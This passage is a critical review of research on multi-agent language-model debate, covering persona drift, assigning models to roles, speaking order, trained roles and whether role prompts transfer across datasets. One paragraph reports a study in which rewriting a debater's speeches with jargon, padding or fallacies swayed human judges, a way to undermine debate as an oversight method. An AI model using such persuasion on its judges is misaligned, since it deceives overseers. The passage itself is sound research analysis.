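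Instructing agents to stand firm in debates backfired, as they were less consistent than when they collaborated. Agents identified themselves as a nationality other than their own in 3.12% of debate messages, compared with 0.26% of collaborative messages. This count includes only explicit phrases such as "As an X agent", so it misses subtler lapses. The agent usually took on a nationality mentioned in the previous message. After debates, 15.59% of agents' private opinions matched neither their earlier opinion nor any opinion expressed in the discussion, compared with 8.85% after collaboration.

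Some of this is the same instability that Hao and colleagues measured. Even when all five agents in a group began with the same opinion, 29% gave a different one after the debate. But the agents also reacted to one another's presence, since the first to speak often changed its opinion after learning only which nationalities were taking part.

Baltaji and colleagues could not measure any effect on accuracy because these questions have no right answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also several generations old, and newer models may hold a persona better. The legal advocates in the study by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the problem still existed in 2026, if the published transcripts came from those prompts.

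### Debates that lose their way

Becker and colleagues studied what they call problem drift, in which a group with expert personas gradually moves away from its task over seven turns. They measure it by scoring the group's answer after each turn from 0 to 1. If *M*ᵣ is the score after turn *r*, then

$$\text{FOCUS}_r = M_r - M_{r-1}$$

and a debate drifts if these changes add up to less than zero over a stretch of turns. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the measure only records that the answer got worse. On a question with one right answer, drift is simply a harmful flip at the level of the group, and the debaters may have stayed on the subject throughout.

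On multiple-choice tests, 7% to 16% of debates drifted at some point. The share was 21% on a test of following instructions and 75% to 89% on writing tasks such as summarizing and translation, where small changes in wording lower the score. Debates that drifted usually did not recover. On StrategyQA, 18.5% of them returned to their earlier score, and on a set of ethical questions 45.4% did. Across the six multiple-choice tests, about 5% of all debates ended with a better answer than they had after the first turn, and 7.5% ended with a worse one.

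The groups nearly always reached a first agreement within two turns, so most of the discussion took place after they had an answer. Eight human experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. They found a lack of progress in 60, poor feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43, and saw no clear error in 29. Becker and colleagues suspect that personas sometimes made agents put their own preferences above the task, but they did not test this by running debates without personas.

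Becker and colleagues tested a fourth agent whose role was to give the others feedback whenever the debate had drifted. They used the answer key to decide when it should step in. On 373 difficult exam questions, the average number of drifting debates fell from 49 to about 40. Discarding the bad turn and generating it again lowered the number to about 36, so the extra role did no better than a second try. Without the answer key, a model has to detect the drift, and when they tried this, about 85% of its warnings were false alarms.

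## Does it matter which model takes which role and who speaks last?

Both choices can change the verdict, but it is hard to use either to improve accuracy reliably. In one study, picking the best model for each role on every question raised accuracy by five to seven points but required about 18 extra model calls per question. Which speaking position has the advantage depends on the design.

### Matching models to roles

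A model's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to which debate role it should play. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, found that Claude 3.5 and Pixtral Large were about equally accurate alone on GPQA, a graduate-level science test (44.4% and 43.1%). When a single model played all three debate roles (affirmative, negative and judge), Claude reached 54.2% and Pixtral only 44.6%. On questions about real-world images, Pixtral fell from 70.3% alone to 62.2% in those roles, while Claude stayed at about 63.5%.

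Their method, Meta-Debate, holds a short competition for each role before the debate begins:

1. A strong model writes two or three scoring criteria for each role, using a description of the role and a few example questions.
2. For each new question, every model drafts a contribution for every role.
3. Every model scores all the drafts, including its own, from 1 to 5 on each criterion.
4. The model with the highest average score for a role takes that role. One model can win several.

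If *S*ᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the score that model *k* gives to model *j*'s draft for role *i*, and there are *m* models, then

$$\bar S_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} S_{ij}^{(k)}, \qquad \pi(i) = \arg\max_{j} \bar S_{ij}$$

where π(*i*) is the model that takes role *i*. In one example, a draft for the negative side simply agreed with the affirmative side's wrong answer and scored 2. Another model's draft pointed out the mistake and scored 5.

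The researchers tried this on two debate systems. The first has the two sides and judge described above. In the second, the roles are reasoning methods: one debater works step by step, one starts from a general principle, and one writes a program.

| Accuracy on 448 GPQA questions (%) | Two sides and a judge | Three reasoning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large in every role | 44.6 | 50.5 |
| Nova Premier in every role | 52.5 | 54.5 |
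| Claude 3.5 in every role | 54.2 | 58.9 |
| Three random assignments | 50.7, 52.2, 55.6 | 53.6, 58.3, 60.3 |
| Meta-Debate | 59.2 | 66.3 |

Meta-Debate answered 22 more questions correctly than the best single model in the first system and 33 more in the second. If we treat the results as independent samples, chance would produce gaps at least that large about 14% and 2% of the time. Meta-Debate beat the best random assignment by only 16 and 27 questions, and chance would produce gaps at least that large about 28% and 6% of the time. A test that paired the results question by question might be more sensitive. Matching models to roles probably helps, since Meta-Debate came first in both systems, but its advantage over the best random assignment is uncertain.

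The paper's headline figure is much larger, an improvement of "up to 74.8%" over using one model for every role. This must be a relative gain, because adding 74.8 percentage points to even the paper's lowest single-model score, 28.9%, would exceed 100%. On GPQA, the largest relative gain is about 32%, from 44.6% to 59.2%.

Meta-Debate also uses much more computation than the methods it beats. With three models and three roles, it needs nine drafts and nine rounds of scoring, or about 18 calls, before the debate starts. The first round of the debate takes only three calls. None of the baselines had this extra computation, so a vote over the nine drafts would have been a fairer comparison.

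It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from matching models to roles. For the affirmative role on science questions, the first scoring criterion is accuracy, which includes reaching the right answer. The competition therefore partly selects for a good answer before the debate begins. Submitting the highest-scoring draft without a debate would show how much the debate and the roles add.

Another useful comparison would be between Meta-Debate and the best fixed assignment. Three models can fill three roles in 27 ways, and Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested six of them in each system. A designer with some labelled questions could test all 27 once and then use the best one with no extra computation per question. Meta-Debate is more attractive when no labelled questions are available or when the best model for a role changes from one question to the next.

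### Putting the right answer last

The order in which debaters read one another's answers can matter even when the debaters are all copies of one model. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had ten copies answer a question independently. Each copy then read the other answers as a list, revised its own, and voted. The copies had no personas or assigned sides, so "role allocation" in this study means only the order of the answers.

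Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers moved the correct answers to the end of the list, an arrangement they call "Truth Last". They report a gain of up to 22% in their abstract, but the largest gain in their results is 24.4 percentage points. They tested nine models on logical deduction, geometric shapes and competition mathematics. The table shows averages across the three tests.

| Average accuracy (%) | Vote without debate | Ordinary debate | Most common answer last | Right answer last |
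|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.7 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.8 | 76.1 | 83.4 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 80.9 |
| All nine models | 69.1 | 68.9 | 71.3 | 76.7 |

The Truth Last result is a useful measure of how strongly position influences these models. Truth Last is not a usable method, though, because sorting the list requires the answer key, and a program with the key could submit the right answer without a debate.

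That influence does not depend on the answer being right. In another test, Zhang, Liu and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to the same question and varied their order. The model tended to favour whichever kind came later, and adding about 20 answers of the opposite kind after the first 40 was enough to change the result by half. They tested only three questions, which they chose because each had similar numbers of right and wrong answers.

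As a practical substitute, they put the most common answer last. Each copy's consistency score is, in effect, the number of other copies that gave the same answer:

$$C_i = \sum_{k \neq i} \Pr(V_i = V_k)$$

where *V*ᵢ is copy *i*'s current answer. Suppose five copies answer A, three answer B and two answer C. Their scores are 4, 2 and 1, so the list runs from C to B to A. In a longer debate, the program sorts the answers again after each round.

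Averaged over all nine models and three tests, putting the majority's answer last raised accuracy by 2.3 points over ordinary debate, about 30% of the 7.8-point gain from Truth Last. It can't achieve much more of that gain because it puts the majority's answer last even when that answer is wrong, and those are the questions where putting the right answer last could change the verdict.

Part of the substitute's 2.3-point gain only recovers accuracy lost in ordinary debate. The substitute helped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B most. That model's accuracy was nearly eight points lower after ordinary debate than with a simple vote, and sorting the answers brought it back to about the level of the vote. Across all nine models, the substitute beat the vote by 2.1 points, but each debate generated 20 answers per question, so the comparison is fair only if the vote also used 20.

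The benefit also seems to need a large group. The preprint of the study, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), compares group sizes using two models on two tests. With ten copies, sorting raised accuracy by an average of 6.0 points. With three copies, a more usual size for a debate, the average gain was only 0.9 points, and accuracy fell in one of the four comparisons. A debater in a group of three reads just two other answers, so there is little to sort.

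### When debaters speak in turn

The copies in those experiments formed their first answers independently. When debaters speak in turn, each one after the first reads at least one other answer before giving its own. The first speaker's answer can then influence the others, an advantage it would not have if all the debaters answered independently.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of speaking order with teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in turn for four rounds and then voted. The researchers ran ten combinations of models on 798 questions, once with the stronger model first and once with it last. They measured the stronger model's influence as the share of questions on which the team adopted its answer, counting only questions where the stronger and weaker models had answered differently on their own and the team chose one of those two answers.

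The stronger model had much less influence when it spoke last, and the team was less accurate. A designer who puts the best model last, hoping that it will correct the others, may therefore get a worse verdict than by putting it first, at the same cost.

Xu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by giving the stronger model a persona. When that model spoke last, a prompt that made it less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved the team's accuracy. A prompt about extraversion mostly changed how much it wrote. The persona helps here because the designer already knows which debater is more likely to be right and therefore should resist persuasion.

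The first speaker's influence does not always last. The 2025 study *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* had a neutral agent, a Republican and a Democrat debate political topics in all six speaking orders. In the early rounds, all three agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning attitudes when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. The topics have no correct answer, so the study measured attitudes rather than accuracy.

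### The last word before a judge

In a judged debate, the second speaker can answer what its opponent has just said, and nobody can reply to its final speech. Carro and colleagues measured the combined effect of these two advantages in debates about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Each pair of models held 290 debates in which they took turns. If position made no difference, the second speaker would win between about 128 and 162 of them 95% of the time. It won significantly more than half in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

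Having the last word may not fully explain the second speaker's advantage. The first speaker chose its side after reading about a judge who disagreed with it, which often led models to switch sides. But the actual judge had no instructions to hold those opinions, so the first speaker may often have chosen the less plausible side and left the easier one to its opponent. Carro and colleagues repeated each debate with the other model choosing and speaking first, but this would not remove the problem if both models chose the same side.

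Simultaneous speeches, which Khan and colleagues also used, remove the second speaker's advantage because neither debater gets an extra reply. The two speeches in a round do not refer to each other, so the judge can read them in either order. Carro and colleagues had each pair of models argue both sides of every question and had the judge read every debate in both orders, which produced 24 verdicts per question across six pairings.

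Judging the same speeches in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels any preference for a position. This doesn't work when debaters take turns, because the second speech answers the first and would make no sense before it. Researchers can only run a new debate with the other model opening. That treats the two models equally, but one of them still has the last word in every debate.

Balancing the order removes the advantage of position, but a debater can still gain from its style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each read one debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, a model had rewritten one side's speeches using techniques such as jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. The rewrites moved judgments towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage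 points. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

### Roles learned in training

All the roles so far came from a designer's prompt or from a choice between existing models. Training can also teach debaters to behave differently from one another. *Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) did this with teams of small models solving mathematics problems over two rounds of debate.

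Each debater starts with a short prompt, such as an instruction to stick to its point of view or to use the others' opinions as advice. It also has a role embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. Debaters get a reward when the text of their responses resembles the correct answer. A "mixing network" combines estimates of how well each debater is doing into one estimate for the team, so the debaters train towards a common goal.

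That common goal could make all the debaters behave alike, so Li and colleagues added a module that rewards differences. It summarises each debater's behaviour as a variable *z*, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution *N*, and scores the dissimilarity of debaters *i* and *j* as

$$D_{ij} = \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(N_i \,\|\, N_j) - \beta\,\mathrm{MI}(z_i, z_j)$$

The KL divergence grows as the two distributions move apart. The mutual information (MI) grows as one debater's behaviour becomes easier to predict from the other's. The weights α and β set the balance between them. Two debaters therefore score highly if they behave differently and each one's behaviour is hard to predict from the other's.

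The study compared the trained teams with ordinary debate among untrained copies, using seven base models and seven mathematics datasets. For each model, the average gain was between 3.8 and 6.3 points. The 18.3-point gain that Li and colleagues report for Mistral-7B is from one dataset, and the model's average gain was the smallest of the seven.

Training on mathematics problems might improve the debaters even if they learned no separate roles. To check this, Li and colleagues removed parts of the method for six of the models:

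| Version of the trained team | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Without the role prompts | −3.8 |
| Without the mixing network | −3.9 |
| Without the module that rewards differences | −5.1 |

Without the module that rewards differences, the trained teams were on average no more accurate than untrained ones. This is the study's best evidence that learned differences improved the verdicts. It is also the study's closest comparison of learned and prompted roles, because these teams kept their role prompts. Li and colleagues did not test untrained debaters with the same prompts, so we don't know exactly how much more accurate learned roles are than prompting alone.

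The individual results are noisy. Li and colleagues describe testing 100 questions per dataset, but some of their scores, such as 73.77%, are impossible with 100 questions, so the sample sizes must have varied. On the hardest dataset, two of the models did better with parts of the method removed. The study also doesn't compare the debaters with a self-consistency baseline or a single model trained with the same reward, and either comparison could show that a team of debaters is unnecessary.

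How well learned roles work may also depend on the length of the debate. On school word problems, a Llama 2 team's accuracy fell from 33% after two rounds to 26% after three. In *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate with Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a single model, without separate roles, both to solve problems and to use the different lines of reasoning it will meet in a debate.

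## Does a role design that works on one dataset work on another?

A role design that works on one dataset often doesn't work on another. An instruction to disagree can help on trick questions but lower accuracy on medical exams, and a critic that helps a model find errors in a table may not help it fill the table's gaps. Designs transfer best between nearly identical datasets, though very few studies of debate directly test whether they transfer.

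### How to test transfer

In a transfer test, researchers choose role prompts using some datasets, then score the debate on other datasets without changing the prompts. They should report the worst result as well as the mean, because a designer rarely knows what kind of question the debaters will get next.

The numbers in this example are invented. An opponent joins a debate, and the designer can tell it to mostly agree or mostly disagree.

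| Accuracy (%), invented numbers | Dataset A | Dataset B | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent mostly agrees | 70 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Opponent mostly disagrees | 58 | 52 | 55 | 52 |

A designer who tunes on each dataset separately picks the agreeing opponent for A and the disagreeing one for B, and reports an average accuracy of 61%. Swapping the two prompts gives 58% on A and 40% on B, an average of 49%. The 12-point difference comes from tuning to each dataset. The two prompts have the same mean accuracy across the datasets, so only their worst-case accuracy gives a reason to prefer one.

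A low score may simply mean that a dataset is hard, so it is better to compare gains over a baseline. Let *b* be the accuracy of the baseline on dataset *d*, and let *a* be the accuracy there of the role prompt *r* that the designer chose without using *d*. The transferred gain is

$$G_d = a_d(r_{-d}) - b_d$$

Suppose debate without roles scores 55% on dataset A and 50% on dataset B. Roles tuned on the same dataset they are tested on look useful in both cases, raising accuracy by 15 points on A and 2 points on B. Roles tuned on the other dataset raise accuracy by 3 points on A but lower it by 10 points on B.

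Researchers can tune role prompts through informal trial and error. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), an advocate and a skeptic argue over an essay's score before a judge. The researchers developed the three role prompts through "iterative experimentation, including pilot runs". This is a normal way to write prompts, but a designer who wants the same result on other material may have to repeat the work.

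### Telling the opponent to agree

The best-known evidence on tuning is now mostly of historical interest because it comes from GPT-3.5. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of debate with non-debate methods on seven datasets. One kind was the 2023 design with an affirmative debater, a judge and an opponent told in its prompt that it disagrees. This design did worst on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical licensing questions, scoring about seven points below Medprompt, which shows a model some worked examples and combines several of its answers.

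The researchers then added one sentence to the opponent's prompt: "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". Changing X improved accuracy by about 15 points on 376 of the medical questions. The same sentence improved accuracy by about five points in a debate among equal copies and made hardly any difference in *ChatEval*. With X at 90, the opponent design went from the worst method on MedQA to the best.

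The 15-point gain is weak evidence that having an opponent helps. Before the change, the final answers were on average less accurate than the first debater's opening answers, because the opponent objected even when those were right. An opponent that agrees 90% of the time seldom objects, so much of the gain probably came from effectively removing the role. The record on MedQA isn't a clean test either, because the 376 questions that Smit and colleagues used to pick the value come from MedQA and make up as much as 30% of the test.

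The pattern reversed on counter-intuitive arithmetic, where accuracy was higher when the opponent disagreed. But the dataset has only 50 questions, with two candidate answers added to each, so guessing would score 50%. In the main comparison, the best version of every method scored between 48% and 56%. I trust the direction of the reversal more than its size, because the direction fits the original design's results on trick questions.

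Smit and colleagues also tested whether settings transfer between datasets. They split six of the datasets into a medical group and a non-medical group of three each. For each dataset, they chose every method's settings, such as the number of rounds and the prompt wording, by average accuracy on the other two datasets in its group.

On the medical datasets, the opponent design fell below the single-model average and every other method beat it. On the other datasets, every method except the opponent design and self-consistency fell below that average. Settings chosen on similar datasets therefore often failed to beat one model answering alone. The non-medical results are shaky because GPT-3.5 was close to guessing on two of the three datasets. On the graduate science questions, for example, the best scores ranged from 24% to 33%, and guessing gets 25%.

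The wording of the prompts may have contributed, since prompts reused without changes can contain language specific to the dataset they were first written for. The published instructions for the opponent design welcome the debaters to a "medical question answering competition", and the paper lists no separate version for arithmetic or science.

Changing the model is a separate test of whether a design transfers. The tuned agreement value also worked for GPT-4 on MedQA, but not for Mixtral 8x7B. Smit and colleagues suggest differences in architecture might explain this. Mixtral may also have been worse at following an instruction about percentages.

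### The same opponent on thirteen datasets

The closest thing to a frozen-prompt test of a debate role in 2026 is *M3MAD-Bench*. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same opponent design with its official settings on seven text datasets and six with images, using up to 500 questions from each. They also ran the role-free debate of Du and colleagues. The table shows the change from a single plain answer, calculated from their text results.

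| Change in accuracy (points) | Opponent design: mean | Opponent design: worst dataset | Debate without roles: mean | Debate without roles: worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12.8 | −18.2 | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| InternLM3-8B | −3.1 | −9.4 | +1.0 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −12.8 | −34.4 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −1.7 | −4.8 | +1.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −5.2 | −10.6 | +2.5 | −1.4 |

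The opponent design improved accuracy on 5 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset, by at most 3.6 points. It again did badly on medical questions, where all five models lost accuracy on both datasets, by 8.8 points on average. On the two mathematics datasets, InternLM3-8B improved slightly and Qwen2.5-14B had no net change.

Subject matter doesn't explain all of these losses. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75.0% to 40.6% on one of the mathematics datasets, while the larger model in the same family held steady with the same prompts. The drop looks more like a failure in the procedure than the result of bad arguments. Perhaps a small judge model could not produce a verdict in the required format.

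Results on image tasks were equally uneven. InternVL3-14B gained 7.2 points on one set of visual mathematics problems and lost 10.4 on a general test of visual knowledge.

Debate without roles transferred much better, losing at most 3.8 points anywhere in the table. The two designs also differ in the number of debaters and in whether a judge decides, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the opponent's role. Li and colleagues kept the original wording throughout, so this is a fair test of the published design, but a milder opponent might have done better on every dataset.

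### One critic, several kinds of answer

Data cleaning, or finding and fixing errors in tables, lets researchers change the kind of answer while keeping the subject much the same. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), one model proposes an answer and a critic checks it against the data table for up to three rounds. The results table shows scores for Claude 4 Sonnet. They use different measures, so only their signs and intervals are comparable.

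| Task | What the model must supply | Alone → with critic | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong cells (100 tables) | Yes or no for each cell | 19.1 → 46.5 | +27.3 (21.7 to 33.1) |
| Finding errors (50 questions) | Yes or no | 82.0 → 84.0 | +2.0 (−12 to 16) |
| Matching records (50 questions) | Yes or no | 98.0 → 100 | +2.0 (0 to 6) |
| Matching columns (50 questions) | A mapping | 96.8 → 95.7 | −1.0 (−5 to 2) |
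| Planning a clean-up (50 tasks) | A list of operations | 87.1 → 85.5 | −1.6 (−10.8 to 3.9) |
| Filling a gap (50 questions) | A value | 76.0 → 64.0 | −12.0 (−30 to 6) |
| Repairing wrong cells (100 tables) | A value for each cell | 20.6 → 46.7 | +26.1 (19.7 to 32.7) |

The critic tended to help when the answer was yes or no and to hurt when the model had to supply a value. But five of the seven intervals include zero, and the only clear gain on a yes-or-no task was on wrong cells. On filling gaps, the debate spoiled seven answers and corrected one (exact test, *p* = 0.07). A later comparison on 84 planning tasks gives somewhat better evidence of harm, with an adversarial critic lowering the score by a significant seven points.

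Repairing wrong cells breaks the pattern altogether, because it requires values and the critic helped a great deal. Parmar and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether the critic can check each item against the table. They turn this into a condition that refines the balance of corrective and harmful flips. Let *A* be the accuracy before the debate, *p*ᶜ the chance that the critic judges an item correctly, and *p*ʳ the chance that the model finds the right replacement once the critic has caught an error. The critic helps if

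$$(1-A)\,p_c\,p_r > A\,(1-p_c)$$

For finding wrong cells, *A* is 0.19 and *p*ʳ is about 1, since removing a false alarm needs no new idea. The critic therefore only has to be right more than 19% of the time. For planning a clean-up, *A* is 0.87 and the researchers estimate *p*ʳ at roughly 0.2, so the critic would have to be right 97% of the time. The same prompt can therefore succeed on one task and fail on another even if the critic is equally accurate on both.

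Parmar and colleagues report that the condition predicts the direction of the effect on all nine of their tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their table of predictions rates the critic's accuracy only as "high" or "low", and the replacement chances are rough estimates. With inputs this imprecise, many rules would fit nine results.

The gain on wrong cells also depended on the model. It was about 7.5 points for Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek R1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 31 points at first, but the single model had scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because a program could not read its output. Giving the single model stricter formatting instructions reduced the gain to 1.4 points.

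### Six critics, four tasks

Parmar and colleagues also tried six wordings of the critic's prompt on four of the tasks, which amounts to a small transfer test. Each entry is the change in points from a single model, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Critic's instructions | Planning | Filling gaps | Wrong cells | Finding errors | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
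| Adversarial | −6.7 | −2.0 | +18.5 | −2.0 | +2.0 | −6.7 |
| Adversarial language removed | −7.4 | −3.0 | +21.9 | +1.0 | +3.1 | −7.4 |
| Check the facts | −2.9 | −1.5 | +12.3 | +1.0 | +2.2 | −2.9 |
| Constructive | −2.8 | −1.5 | +27.2 | +4.0 | +6.7 | −2.8 |
| Checklist | +1.2 | −10.5 | +12.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 | −10.5 |
| Minimal | +1.1 | −6.5 | +22.6 | −16.0 | +0.3 | −16.0 |

Every critic beats the single model on average across the four tasks, but does worse than it in the worst case. Without the wrong-cells task, no critic beats the single model on average.

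A designer who tuned on planning alone would pick the checklist, which then loses 10.5 points on filling in missing values. One checklist item has the critic check whether a value already exists in the table. That is a sensible way to catch an invented column, but a missing value is by definition not in the table, and the critic wrongly rejected 66% of the valid values proposed to fill gaps.

Tuning on several tasks works better. Whichever task is held out, the constructive critic has the best average on the other three. Using it everywhere gives a mean gain of 6.7 points, against 7.7 for picking the best critic on each task, so tuning to each task would add only one point here. Some of the constructive critic's scores are based on 20 examples, though, so its lead may not be real. None of the six wordings made debate useful for filling gaps, and on these tasks the choice of critic mattered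 less than where it was used.

Giving the critic tools for checking changed the result on planning. The critic could run code on the table, and the other model accepted only objections that cited evidence. This design beat the single model by 5.3 points, while a single model that checked its own work with the same tools did no better than before. Results for this design are reported only for planning, so it is unknown whether it works on other datasets.

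### Roles learned on one subject and frozen

Very few other studies test the same debate roles on new datasets. Ferreira and colleagues come close. They chose personas without regard to the task, used them unchanged on five tasks, and found that the personas lowered average accuracy on all five. Most of the remaining evidence comes from teams of models that divide up work and pass messages, and these teams may not behave like debaters.

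The most thorough of these tests is by So, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*. One of their methods generates a set of roles for a dataset and learns from 60 examples which agents should read each other's messages. They built a team this way for each of six datasets, from law to mathematics, then froze each team and scored it on the other five. With GPT-oss-20B, teams averaged 57.5% on the datasets they were built for and about 46% across the 30 transfers to other datasets.

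Most of the accuracy loss came from the roles. Accuracy fell by 13.0 points on average when So and colleagues kept a team's connections but swapped in roles from another dataset, and by 1.2 points when they kept the roles but swapped the connections. In one transcript, a "Legal Text Extractor" tries to calculate the efficiency of an engine, and in another, an agent answers "True" to a multiple-choice question.

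That second failure accounts for much of the average loss. The team built for StrategyQA, whose questions all have yes-or-no answers, scored 0.6% on legal questions, far below guessing, and 0.1% on science questions. Without that team's transfers, the average loss shrinks from about 11 points to less than 5. Much of what looks like specialised expertise is an instruction about the form of the answer, which a designer could move out of the role prompt.

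Building one team from a mixture of all six datasets worked well with GPT-oss-20B but failed badly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. With GPT-oss-20B, the mixed team averaged 56.8%, nearly as good as six separate teams built from the same number of examples, a result So and colleagues call promising. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixed team averaged 22% and the separate teams 49%.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-aware Policy Optimization*, moved five systems from competition mathematics to school word problems, questions that require combining several documents, and programming. A system that kept one fixed design scored 8.5 points lower on average than when it was trained on the target task. A system with a fixed team of agents lost 3.5 points. Two systems that assemble a team for each question from a fixed menu of agents lost less than the others, though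 both had to learn from examples how to do so.

Whether a role design works on another dataset depends heavily on how similar the two datasets are. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) tuned prompts and the choice of models on one mathematics benchmark and tested them on another, in both directions. The results differed by −1.2 and +0.2 points from those of tuning on the target benchmark. The two benchmarks are so alike that these results are weak evidence about transfer from mathematics to medicine. In *EvolveRouter* (2026), a program learned which agents to consult on one set of multi-document questions, and its choices worked poorly on three other question sets. Prompts tuned on the original set recovered part of the loss on two of the three. Clearer instructions seem to transfer better than a division of labour.

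### Do generated roles avoid tuning?

If roles that work on one dataset fail on another, a designer could have a model write new roles for each question. But someone still has to write the prompt that generates the roles, and can tune it after seeing the scores.

The generator may also receive a lot of information about the dataset. In *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), a model writes each role's starting prompt after reading which benchmark the team will face, how it scores answers and the agent's position in the team. The prompt must include the benchmark's required answer format. Meta-Debate, which assigns models to roles question by question, needs no labelled data, but its scoring criteria come from a model that has read example questions.

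Some tailoring of the role generator to a dataset is harmless. Anyone who uses a debate knows whether the question is about law and whether the answer should be a letter or a number, and the StrategyQA team is an example of what happens when roles have the wrong format built in. Tailoring becomes a problem when the designer revises the generator until its roles do well on the test questions, because the roles then look new for every question even though the prompt that generates them is fitted to one dataset.

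A fair test would keep the generator's prompt, its model and any rule for choosing among its roles fixed, then compare the scores of debates with and without those roles on unseen datasets. The *MALLM* generator of Becker and colleagues could be used for this test. The closest existing test, by So and colleagues, is inconclusive because they generated roles only once per dataset and compared teams transferred from another dataset with teams built for the target dataset.
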